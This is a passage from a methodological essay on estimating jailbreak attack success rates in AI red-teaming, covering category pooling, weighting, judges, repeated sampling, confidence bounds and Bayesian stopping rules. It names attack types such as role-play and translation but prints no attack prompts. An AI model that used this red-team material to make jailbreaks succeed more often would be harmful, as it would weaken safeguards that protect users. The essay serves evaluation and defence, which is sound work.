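Similar topics are a less reliable guide to which categories can be pooled. Helm and colleagues found that categories with similar wording produce similar maps of the models, with a correlation of 0.649 between the two kinds of distance, but similar maps don't imply equal rates. Three of the MLCommons hazards concern sex, and their rates for unchanged prompts are 5.2%, 7.3% and 20.3%. Before their experiment, Helm and colleagues had merged some small categories by topic, putting self-harm under hate speech. Under attack, the corresponding MLCommons hazards have rates of 16.1% and 21.8%, and a merged category would hide that difference.

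Software can search for groups instead. *Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions* (2019) describes a package that assesses whether each pair of patient groups is exchangeable and identifies subsets to pool. But eleven hazards make 55 pairs, and five attempts per hazard would be enough to settle very few of them. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) models the differences directly, using a Bayesian model of attack success in which the effect of language can vary with the attack strategy and the harm category. Researchers therefore don't have to treat the categories as either equal or unrelated.

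Pooling over hazards within one attack type may be safer than pooling over attack types. In the MLCommons results, the hazards' success rates under attack span eight percentage points. Rates vary more by attack type, with role-play and template attacks succeeding 35.7% of the time and wrapper and schema attacks 32.8%, while four other types were between 12.0% and 14.9%. A team with few attempts could reasonably smooth each hazard's estimate toward the attack type's rate over all hazards, provided that the hazards respond similarly to the attack. RedTWIZ, whose category planner kept a separate record for each attack type, made the opposite choice.

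Pooling across target models is riskier. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attack methods against three models on the same 50 requests. With a language model as the judge, one method succeeded on 22%, 36% and 100% of requests against the three models. The average, 52.7%, is more than 16 points from each model's rate.

### How the split of attempts changes a pooled rate

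Even when pooling is reasonable, the pooled rate depends on where the team made its attempts, as RedTWIZ's runs against Claude showed. Take the categories with true rates of 5% and 40% again. If 90% of the attempts go to the first, the pooled rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%.

With an even split, the pooled rate is 22.5%, although the model and the attacks are the same. Different splits can therefore reverse a comparison between models. A second model with rates of 4% and 30% is safer in both categories, but its pooled rate with an even split is 17%, twice the 8.5% that the first model gets with a 90/10 split.

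The remedy is to estimate each category separately and then combine the estimates with weights chosen in advance:

| Weights | Weight on the 5% category | Weight on the 40% category | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts, 90/10 | 90% | 10% | 8.5% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Usage, if 2% of harmful requests are in the weak category | 98% | 2% | 5.7% |
| An attacker who always picks the weak category | 0% | 100% | 40% |

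Equal weights are easy to reproduce, and they stop a team from improving its score by testing mostly strong categories. But the result depends on the choice of categories. Splitting the weak category in two would raise the equal-weight average from 22.5% to 28.3% with no change to the model.

Usage weights give a more practical measure, the rate at which harmful requests succeed in real use, but they require data on what people ask for. The data may come from ordinary users who don't represent the threat in question, and a determined attacker won't make requests in the same proportions. Chouldechova and colleagues want every ASR to come with a stated "goal distribution", which specifies how likely each harmful request is, and usage weights are one way to provide it.

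Weighting by prompt counts is common but hard to defend on either ground. Helm and colleagues calculate a model's overall ASR over all 2,622 prompts, so violence gets 17% of the weight and drug manufacturing 3%. The harmless control gets almost 10%, and answering one of its requests counts as a success.

Reweighting can't make up for too few attempts in a category. With 100 attempts split 90/10 between two categories, the pooled rate has a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The equal-weight average's standard deviation is 7.8 points, because half of its weight is on just ten attempts. An even split would reduce the equal-weight average's standard deviation to 3.8 points. A team that knows which average it will report should divide its attempts among the categories to suit that average.

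The centre for shrinkage requires another set of weights. When τ is zero, the most precise estimate of the average rate weights categories by their number of attempts, and when τ is very large, it weights them equally. For values of τ in between, each category's weight is proportional to n/(n + k), where n is its number of attempts and k is the shrinkage strength. For categories with 90 and 10 attempts and k = 28, the weights are 74% and 26% instead of 90% and 10%, and the centre in the example is about 14%.

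### Rates that measure different things

Two ASRs can have identical weights and still not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues require that it make sense to compare the quantities behind the rates, which they call conceptual coherence, and that each rate be a valid measurement of its quantity. They draw an analogy with medicine, where nobody would call one treatment better than another because its two-year survival rate was higher than the other's three-year rate.

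Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods. Each method had about 50 chances per prompt, but the unmodified prompts had only one. For one Llama 2 model, the evaluation reported a baseline of 31% and a score of 88% for the best jailbreak method. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unmodified prompt, at a setting that makes responses more random, at least one succeeded for 83% of prompts. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage may have come from the extra chances.

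Categories may not measure what their names suggest. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten prompts on political activities in the same evaluation's set of 160, only one would clearly break the developer's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Some adult-content prompts were ordinary questions, such as how paid subscriptions work, and baseline ASRs in certain categories reached 80% to 94%. If two of 16 categories have a rate of 90% because many of their prompts don't clearly break the policy, and the others have 25%, the equal-weight average is 33%. Pooling with such categories would raise the estimates for all the others.

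Nguyen and colleagues show how much a success rate can depend on the definition of success. An attack method that uses translation succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when any response without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success. It succeeded in only four (2.7%) when a language model graded the responses and also considered how specific and convincing they were. This change in definition moved the method from first to last among eight. Of 50 final responses the researchers inspected from one target, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

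Their results also show the effect of unequal budgets. On one target, a rewriting method scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception scored 32% with one. When both had up to five responses, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The researchers caution that rewriting also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses isn't the only difference. They didn't repeat the full experiment, and each of these rates is based on 50 requests, which gives it a standard error of 5 to 7 points.

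Two judges can agree closely on which models are weakest but give very different attack success rates. In Helm and colleagues' study, the two judges' rates for the models had a correlation of 0.86, but they averaged 51.3% and 22.6%. A team could use either judge to rank models, but it shouldn't pool counts from both or shrink one judge's rates toward the other's.

Changing the set of target models causes a similar problem. MLCommons reports how many percentage points attacks add to the rate of unsafe responses. This figure fell from 19.8 in version 0.5 of the benchmark to 7.6 in version 1.0, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. The choice of models alone could account for much of the drop. In version 1.0, the increase averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an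 average of about −0.5 for the five larger ones. If there had been five smaller models and three larger ones, with the same average for each size, the overall figure would have been about 13.

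## Three samples per prompt: zero counts and repeated attempts

A team also has to decide how many times to send each prompt. Language model output is usually partly random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared a safety test that samples three responses per prompt with one that samples up to a hundred.

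### Three responses or a hundred

Broadwater took about 225 prompts, five per category, from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark with a detailed list of risk categories. Each prompt was tested on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The shallow test sampled three responses per prompt at temperature zero. Temperature sets how random the choice of words is, and at zero a model should always pick the most likely next word. The deep test sampled each of the same prompts 100 times at temperature zero, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

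The prompts were plain requests, not attacks designed to get past a model's defences. A response was bad if it was harmful or incoherent, or if the model should have refused. In the statistics, a bad response counts as a successful attempt.

In the shallow test, 14.4% of responses were bad on average. Three models had shares between about 7% and 11%, and the fourth had 31.9%. In 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs, all three responses were fine. Broadwater warns that these are observed shares, not estimated failure probabilities, and reserves the term "estimated failure probability" for repeated sampling. That distinction is clearly right for a single prompt with only three responses.

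The models had broadly similar category scores in the shallow test. In the deep test, models with similar category scores had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two, and some models changed places in the ranking. Many prompts that had looked safe occasionally produced bad responses, even at temperature zero. For most prompts, the failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 responses. The paper shows each model's deep-test rates only in charts, without intervals, so it's hard to tell how reliable these differences are. The category scores also give half marks for a refusal or partial compliance, so part of the disagreement between the two tests may come from the scoring.

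A category average can easily miss a prompt that fails occasionally. Each model's category score is based on 15 responses, three for each of five prompts. If four of the prompts never fail and the fifth fails 20% of the time, three samples per prompt will show no failures in that category about half the time.

Broadwater also concludes that shallow testing systematically underestimates how often failures occur. It does underestimate the number of prompts that ever fail, but it shouldn't underestimate the average failure rate. If responses to a prompt are independent and have a fixed chance of being bad, the raw rate is unbiased however few responses there are. At the same temperature, three responses per prompt should therefore give the same average rate as a hundred, apart from chance.

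Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that one refusal doesn't rule out a harmful answer to the same request later. But when they sent unchanged requests several times, the success rate was 100% if the judge only checked for refusal phrases and 50% if a language model graded the answers. They leave open whether repeated sampling reveals harmful answers that the model usually suppresses, or mostly produces incoherent answers that the judge counts as successes.

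### What zero successes can rule out

If an attack has a true success rate of θ, it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − θ)^n. A high rate makes such a run unlikely, so a run of failures is evidence against high rates. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which the run would have a probability of just 5%:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If all three attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 1 − 0.368, or about 63%. An attack that works more than half the time could plausibly have failed all three times.

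A uniform prior gives a slightly lower bound. After n failures, the posterior is Beta(1, n + 1), and the probability that the rate is above x is (1 − x)^(n+1). Setting this to 5% gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is the exact bound for n + 1 failures.

| Attempts, all failed | Laplace estimate | Exact upper bound | Upper bound with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 63% | 53% |
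| 5 | 14% | 45% | 39% |
| 30 | 3.1% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

For larger n the exact bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The bound falls below 1% only after 299 attempts without a success.

The exact bound will be too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true rate is. The Bayesian bound has a 5% chance of being too low only if the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Neither guarantee covers a whole grid at once. With an error rate of up to 5%, about six bounds in a grid of 126 cells could be too low.

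The table also shows why a smoothed estimate needs an interval beside it. Laplace smoothing gives 20% both for no successes in three attempts and for nine successes in 48. With a uniform prior, the upper bound is 53% in the first case and about 30% in the second. Under the same prior, after three failed attempts there is still a 41% chance that the true rate is above 20%.

As in the earlier grid of twenty cells, smoothing each record separately gives estimates that are much too high for the group. Broadwater's shallow test had about 735 prompt–model pairs with three good responses. A Beta prior that reproduces the published shares, 14.4% and 81.7%, would put the average failure rate of those pairs near 1%, compared with the 20% from smoothing each record separately. Any one pair's record alone, though, is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%.

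### Intervals for small counts

For cells with some successes, the usual interval is the raw rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. Besides having no width when every attempt has the same result, it can extend to impossible rates. Bowyer and colleagues show that its lower end falls below zero whenever the raw rate is above zero but less than

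1/(1 + n/1.96²).

With three attempts, the standard 95% (Wald) interval is unusable for all four possible results. Zero or three successes give an interval of zero width, one success gives a lower bound below 0%, and two give an upper bound above 100%. If an attack works 10% of the time, there is a 73% chance that all three attempts fail and the interval is 0% to 0%. At that success rate, the 95% interval contains the true rate only 24% of the time.

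Bootstrapping doesn't help with a zero count. It recalculates the rate on many random samples of the recorded results, and if those results contain no successes, neither will the samples. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, points this out for one of its own cells, where the bootstrap interval is 0.0% to 0.0% but the exact upper bound is 3.6%.

Three better intervals are in common use. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error at each candidate rate, not at the raw rate. The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the binomial distribution itself and excludes a rate only if the observed count would be too unlikely under it. The Bayesian interval takes the middle 95% of the Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) posterior. These are the two-sided 95% intervals, in percent:

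| Successes/attempts | Normal approximation | Wilson | Exact | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0/3 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 56 | 0 to 71 | 0.6 to 60 |
| 1/3 | −20 to 87 | 6 to 79 | 0.8 to 91 | 7 to 81 |
| 0/5 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 43 | 0 to 52 | 0.4 to 46 |
| 1/5 | −15 to 55 | 4 to 62 | 0.5 to 72 | 4 to 64 |
| 3/30 | −0.7 to 21 | 3 to 26 | 2 to 27 | 4 to 26 |
| 0/100 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 to 3.6 | 0.03 to 3.6 |

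The exact upper limits for zero successes are higher here than in the earlier table because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The difference can change a conclusion, since five failures in five attempts exclude a true rate of 50% with the one-sided bound (45%) but not with the two-sided one (52%). *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, makes the same point about defences that take a vote among several copies of a prompt, where even a unanimous result needs at least six votes to establish a majority at the two-sided 95% level.

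Bowyer and colleagues don't recommend the exact interval, because it is usually wider than necessary. Their simulated evaluations had 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which exactly matches the uniform prior. When they drew the rates from a narrower range, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small samples, which is safer than being too narrow.

When a team wants to show that a model is safe, though, the exact method is the better choice for an upper bound on a cell without successes, because the Wilson and uniform-prior bounds can be too low. After three failures, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 47%. But an attack with a true rate of 48% would fail three times in a row 14% of the time, nearly three times the 5% error rate that a 95% bound is supposed to have. The uniform-prior bound is off by less, since an attack with a true rate of 53% would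 fail three times in a row 10% of the time.

### Why repeats are not new prompts

All these formulas assume that attempts are independent and have the same success rate. A hundred responses to one prompt may fit that assumption well, but they only measure the rate for that prompt. To draw conclusions about a harm category, a team needs to know how rates vary from prompt to prompt.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, work out the consequences for AI agents that attempt each task several times. Their tasks correspond to a red team's prompts. Suppose there are M tasks with r runs each, and the tasks are a random sample of all the tasks the team cares about. The average success rate then has variance

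τ²/M + σ²/(Mr),

where τ² and σ² have the same meaning as in the shrinkage formula, with tasks in place of cells. More runs per task shrink the second term but leave the first one unchanged. Only more tasks reduce both.

Milletarì and Kundu simulate an agent that runs each of 20 tasks 20 times, with true success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 100%. The average success rate is 48%. Its standard error is 0.073 when the calculation keeps the tasks separate and 0.025 when it pools all 400 runs as if they were independent. The smaller figure would be right for 400 different tasks with one run each, but here the 400 runs give only as much precision as about 47 independent ones. Milletarì and Kundu also calculate the standard error for several numbers of runs, up to 100 per task, and the pooled figure keeps falling even though there are still only 20 tasks.

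The 0.073 applies to the wider population of tasks. The standard error for the average on just those 20 tasks is 0.020, because the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that each additional answer to the same question reduces the variance by less. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third compared with one answer, and four cut it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Extra questions also help less when they share a source. On DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage of text, accounting for the shared passages made Miller's standard error about three times as large.

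The loss depends on the correlation ρ between two attempts on the same prompt. With an average rate p, ρ equals τ²/[p(1 − p)], and repeating each prompt r times multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + (r − 1)ρ

compared with the same number of independent attempts. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. If ρ is zero, repeats are as good as new prompts. If ρ is one, every repeat gives the same result as the first attempt and adds nothing.

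Broadwater's shares allow a rough estimate of ρ. If every response had the same 14.4% chance of being bad, 63% of the prompt–model pairs would have had three good responses, but 81.7% did. The other pairs averaged 2.4 bad responses out of three, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.65 to 0.85. For each model, the 675 or so shallow responses gave only as much information about the model's average as 250 to 290 independent ones. If ρ stayed the same, taking 100 responses per prompt would raise this to between 260 and 340. The team would learn much more about each prompt, but the standard error of the model's average would fall by less than 10%.

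Published intervals don't always account for the correlation between runs of the same prompt. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of how randomness affects jailbreak results, calculates Wilson intervals from 5,000 observations, with five runs for each of 1,000 prompts. If that correlation, ρ, were 0.7, the 5,000 runs would carry about as much information as 1,300 independent runs, and an interval for the wider population of prompts would need to be almost twice as wide. The published intervals are wide enough for the average over those 1,000 prompts alone.

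Changing the wording doesn't necessarily make a prompt independent either. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on mathematics problems generated from templates. The average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. With ten templates, intervals that assumed independence contained the true score only 51% of the time. Red teams that generate many variants of a few prompts may have the same problem, although their ρ could be quite different from the 0.74 that Qiu found for templates.

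A team can't always detect the problem from its own results. In Qiu's test, bootstrapping whole templates improved coverage to only 85%, because ten templates give little information about how much templates differ. Estimating ρ from a separate set of questions and widening the intervals to match brought coverage to 93–98%. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, the grouped standard errors that Miller recommends were also too small when there was little data. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own rate had the right coverage at every sample size. If no attempt has succeeded, the grouped and ordinary standard errors are both zero.

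For a category without any successes, counting prompts instead of attempts gives a bound that doesn't require ρ. A prompt with a success rate of θ withstands all its attempts with probability (1 − θ)^r, which is never more than 1 − θ. If the prompts are a random sample, the chance that all M of them withstand every attempt is therefore at most (1 − p)^M, where p is the category's average rate. The upper bound on that average is

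1 − 0.05^(1/M).

With five prompts per category, as in Broadwater's test, the bound is 45% however often the team repeats them. Treating 500 clean responses as independent would give a bound of 0.6%. The first bound is high because it allows for the worst case, in which some prompts always succeed and the rest never do. If 20% of the possible prompts in a category always succeeded, a random set of five would miss all of them about a third of the time.

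### A minimum count filled by one prompt

Repeated attempts with a single prompt, like attempts with near-copies, can meet the minimum count m in threshold backoff. Suppose m is 5, and one cell has five successes in five attempts, all with the same prompt. The estimate for the whole category is then the cell's own smoothed rate, 86%. Another cell has one success in four attempts with four different prompts, which is below the minimum, so its estimate is the pooled rate. But the second cell provides more information about its category than the first whenever ρ is above about 0.06.

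The design effect gives a fairer count. If each prompt has r attempts, n attempts are worth

n/[1 + (r − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ at 0.75, five attempts on one prompt are worth 1.25, and 500 are worth 1.33. One prompt could never meet a minimum of five. Five prompts with one attempt each would meet it, and so would four prompts with five attempts each.

Shrinkage needs the same correction, since the weight it gives the local rate also grows with n. With a pooled rate of 10% and a strength of ten attempts, five successes in five attempts give an estimate of 40%. If all five attempts come from one prompt and count as 1.25 attempts, the estimate is 20%.

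A team without a good estimate of ρ can set the minimum as a number of distinct prompts, counting close variants as one. Miller suggests publishing the number of groups next to the number of questions. A red team could similarly report the number of prompts next to the number of attempts for every cell, so that readers can see when many attempts come from very few prompts.

However, backing off to the pooled rate shouldn't hide the results of repeated attempts. Five successes in five attempts on one prompt are weak evidence about the category but strong evidence about that prompt, whose success rate has a one-sided 95% lower bound of 55%. The team can report the pooled rate for the category and still list the prompt as a confirmed weakness.

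## Bayesian optimal stopping: how many attempts are enough

A team that gives every prompt the same number of attempts will make too many on some and too few on others. The team can instead check results as they arrive and stop when an estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. The tests used ordinary benchmarks, not attacks, but the package's default setting handles success-or-failure results, so a red team could use it unchanged.

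### One rule for prompts, another for groups

The user chooses a width δ, such as 5 percentage points. For a prompt with s successes in n attempts, optstop calculates a 97% Bayesian interval from the distribution

Beta(s + a, n − s + b).

The pseudo-counts a and b lean slightly towards the prompt's own raw rate at first. Within about 14 attempts, both settle at 0.5, the Jeffreys prior. The prompt gets no more attempts once the interval is narrower than δ.

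If every attempt fails and δ is 5 points, stopping takes 58 attempts. But an attack with a true success rate of 2% fails 58 times in a row 31% of the time. The package therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ when the estimated rate is below 1%. Stopping then takes about 295 straight failures, which the 2% attack would produce only 0.3% of the time.

The second rule applies to a group of prompts, such as all the prompts for one model and one task. It uses a hierarchical model on the log-odds scale, where a rate θ becomes ln[θ/(1 − θ)]. A rate of 50% is 0 on this scale, and 10% is about −2.2.

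1. The group has an average μ and a spread σ, both unknown. By default, μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and σ has an exponential prior with mean 1.
2. Each prompt's log-odds come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
3. The number of successes on each prompt is binomial, given that prompt's rate.

With an average of 10% and a spread of 1, about two thirds of the prompts would have rates between 4% and 23%. The software draws thousands of combinations of μ, σ and the prompts' rates, favouring those that fit the results, and averages the rates in each combination. The group's interval is the shortest range that holds 97% of these averages. When it is narrower than δ, testing stops for the whole group, including any prompts that haven't been run yet. A fallback rule can also end testing when an interval has almost stopped shrinking, but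 under the default settings it would not have triggered in any of the main tests.

Stopping because of the results doesn't invalidate the group's posterior, for the same reason that RedTWIZ's planner didn't invalidate its own posteriors. But the prompts need to be in random order, so that the early ones aren't systematically easier or harder than the rest.

### Savings and errors

Pilditch ran nine tests, each with about 200 items and ten attempts per item. The software made every planned attempt and recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97%, or 81% on average. The largest reductions came from tests scored on a continuous scale. When attempts were scored as success or failure, the reductions were 59% to 84%.

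The early estimates differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. A fixed budget of the same size would have done about as well. Pilditch took plain averages at the same stopping points, over 100 random orders of the items, and these were within 1.7 points of the full result for successes and failures. The rule's main benefit is that a team doesn't have to guess the right budget beforehand.

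In the test with the lowest success rate, about 5%, the rule stopped after 318 attempts on 200 items, or 1.6 per item. Those attempts were enough to estimate the average but give very little information about any one item. In one of the tests with continuous scores, the rule stopped after 54 of the 200 items. If two of 200 attack prompts always worked, a run that stopped after 54 would miss both 53% of the time. A red team looking for weaknesses, and not only estimating an average, shouldn't use the group rule to decide when to stop.

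An interval 5 points wide is also too coarse for a well-defended model, since it could include both 0.5% and 4%. In a simulation where the observed rate over all 2,000 attempts was 0.65%, the rule without its safeguard stopped after 120 attempts and estimated 2.7%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 and estimated 0.8%. However, the safeguard in that simulation applied to estimates below 10%. The package's default cutoff is 1%, so the default settings might not have prevented the early stop at 2.7%.

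### An interval for the tested prompts

In another simulation, intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this mainly to small samples and differences between items. A more specific explanation, which fits the numbers, is that the interval describes the average rate of the items tested, but the simulation compared it with the average rate of the wider population they came from. With the settings used, the choice of items adds as much variance as the ten attempts on each item do. An interval that omits the variance from item choice should contain the population's rate about 82% of the time and have an average width of 7.1 points in the middle range of success rates, close to the 80% and 7.0 points the paper reports.

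A team that wants the rate for a whole harm category therefore needs a wider interval, and its stopping rule should use that interval. Otherwise, the team could stop testing after repeated attempts on a few prompts, when it has barely sampled the category.

### What a full model adds to pseudo-counts

The shrinkage formula needs a pooled rate p and a strength k, and it treats both as known, whether a team picks them by hand or fits them by maximum likelihood. A full hierarchical Bayesian model gives p and k probability distributions, so the estimate and interval for every cell include the uncertainty about both.

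For the eleven MLCommons hazards, the fitted strength was about 28 attempts, but anything from 8 to 70 was plausible. Suppose the pooled rate is 10% and, for simplicity, the strength is either 8 or 70 with equal probability. If the team assumes a strength of 28, the true rate for an untested category has a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. Averaging over the two possible strengths raises this to 7.5 points.

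Suppose all five attempts in a category succeed. The shrunken estimate is 45% with a prior strength of 8, 24% with 28, and 16% with 70. Five straight successes are 27 times as likely with a strength of 8 as with 70, so the result is evidence that categories differ a lot. The full calculation puts 96% of the weight on a strength of 8 and gives an estimate of 44%, so fixing the strength at 28 would have substantially understated the risk.

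HiBayES, the framework that partially pools items, subdomains and domains, performs this kind of calculation after a team has collected its data. Luettgau and colleagues developed it because evaluations were moving from simple questions to complex AI agent tasks, which are expensive to run and so often leave few results to analyse. Optstop deals with the earlier decision of how much data to collect.

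### How borrowed data can make an estimate look precise

Partial pooling narrows a cell's interval by using results from other cells. For example, Pilditch's analysis of whether early stopping changed the scores used nine tests, each checking whether a difference was clearly within a set margin (2 points for successes and failures). Six passed and three were inconclusive. All nine passed once a hierarchical model combined them.

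The test with a success rate near 5% was one of the undecided ones. Based on its own data, the difference could be anywhere from −1.0 to +2.5 points, with a standard error (σ) of about 0.95. The combined model estimated that the true differences varied between tests by only 0.1 points (τ), so the test's own data get about 1% of the weight in its final estimate, using the formula τ²/(τ² + σ²). The conclusion may well be right, but it rests almost entirely on the other eight tests, six of which used a different kind of score.

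Optstop analyses each group separately, so results from one harm category don't affect the estimate for another. If a red team instead links its categories in one model and stops testing each when its interval is narrow enough, a category could meet the stopping rule before anyone has tested it. For example, with a pooled rate of 10% and an estimated spread of 1 point between categories, a category with no attempts has a 97% interval just over 4 points wide, which is within a 5-point limit. Estimated spreads that small are common when there are few attempts per category.

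The stopping rule therefore needs a minimum number of local attempts, each with a different prompt. To set it, the team can choose a success rate that it would be serious to miss, θ*, and require enough attempts to see at least one success 95% of the time:

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − θ*).

This gives 6 attempts for a rate of 40%, 14 for 20%, 29 for 10% and 59 for 5%. Fourteen seems a reasonable default for a first survey of harm categories, because a 20% success rate is a serious weakness. Twelve categories would need 168 attempts. A grid of 126 cells would need 1,764, so a team that can't run that many should apply the minimum to whole categories. Getting a 5-point interval for each category from its own data alone would take at least 72 attempts per category, even if all of them failed, and would lose most of the benefit of pooling.

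A team should keep testing a category after reaching the minimum if the local results conflict with the pooled rate. Suppose the pooled rate is 2%. A category with that true rate would produce two or more successes in 14 attempts about 3% of the time, compared with 80% for a category with a true rate of 20%. A team that sees two successes should therefore keep testing that category, however narrow its interval is. This minimum only determines when testing may stop, whereas the minimum in threshold backoff determines which estimate the team reports.

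### A prior worth 4,000 answers

A full model still needs priors for the pooled rate and the strength, and these can determine the result. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) compares two imaginary models on three tasks. Model A has a true accuracy of 50% on every task. Model B has 52.5% on the first and 50% on the others.

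| | Task 1 (200 questions) | Task 2 (10,000) | Task 3 (20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, correct answers | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Model B, correct answers | 115 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

With bootstrapping, the 95% interval for A's average accuracy minus B's runs from −5.9 to +1.0 points, so it doesn't show which model is better. A hierarchical model gives an interval of −2.1 to −0.3, from which Longjohn and colleagues correctly conclude that B is better.

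However, most of B's estimated lead comes from the priors. Each model's prior has the weight of about 4,000 answers per task, and it is centred on 50% for A but 52.5% for B. If B had answered exactly 100 questions correctly on the first task, as A did, the two models would have had identical results, but these priors would still have put B about one point ahead, with an interval that excludes zero. With A's prior for both models, the actual results would put B only 0.1 points ahead, and the interval would include zero.

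Longjohn and colleagues present the example as a way to use prior knowledge, and they state the priors openly. For a real benchmark, they give each of the two pseudo-counts an exponential prior with a mean of 10,000, which they describe as allowing a wide range of pseudo-counts. The strength, which is the sum of the two pseudo-counts, then averages 20,000 and has only a 0.5% chance of being below 1,000. Thousands of answers per task could outweigh this prior, but for a red team with five attempts per category, it might pool the categories almost completely.

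Optstop's default prior is much weaker, but it is centred on 50% and assigns only about 0.5% probability to a typical rate below 2%. This may partly explain the 2.7% estimate in the simulation. The user can move the centre to a rate from earlier tests. The software also keeps every prompt's rate between 0.25% and 99.75% to avoid numerical problems, so it can't represent an attack that works once in 1,000 attempts.

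A team can check how much its priors matter by refitting the statistical model with a different prior centre and with both weaker and stronger pooling. It should also fit the statistical model to imaginary results in which the models being compared have identical counts. If one still comes out ahead, its lead comes from the prior.

### Five laboratory tasks, 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a safety evaluation that shows partial pooling on small counts. It measured whether AI helps people with little laboratory experience do biological work, so a success means that a participant completed a task, not that an attack on a model worked. The researchers randomly assigned 153 participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models, and gave them eight weeks for five tasks. The main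 outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks.

The table gives the number of successes in each group and the ratio of the groups' success rates. The counts for single tasks follow from the published rates, ratios and differences.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 4/77 (5.2%) | 5/76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
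| Pipetting | 63/77 | 59/76 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 53/77 | 42/76 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 12/77 | 14/76 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 14/77 | 9/76 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 8/77 | 5/76 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the trial can't rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. After seeing how few participants succeeded, they fitted four Bayesian models to the results from all five tasks. Two models estimated the effect on each task independently, and two partially pooled the effects across tasks. One model of each kind also allowed for differences in skill between participants.

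They chose among the models by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Higher scores are better:

| | Independent tasks | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Without participant skill | −364.9 | −362.7 |
| With participant skill | −310.8 | −309.0 |

Allowing for skill improved the score by about 54 points, while pooling improved it by only about two. The results therefore strongly support modelling skill but barely distinguish pooled from independent effects. Hong and colleagues report that the four models gave broadly similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks.

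The chosen model, with pooling and skill, estimates that language models multiply the success rate on a typical new task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the model estimates 1.32 because it also uses hundreds of results from the separate tasks, where the group with language models usually did slightly better. This is reasonable if the effects on the tasks are related, but the interval for the core sequence, 0.69 to 2.35, still includes 1, which would mean no effect.

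Hong and colleagues emphasise that the pooled interval probably rules out an effect above 2.6 times. The interval for the observed core sequence has the same upper limit, 2.62. The two intervals describe different quantities, but pooling mainly raised the lower limit, and a safety team worries most about the upper one. The estimate for a new task also assumes that the task resembles these five. Five tasks give little information about how much such effects vary, so the prior for that variation could matter. The paper describes its priors only as weakly informative. It compares different model structures but reports no results with different priors.

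### What a reader can check

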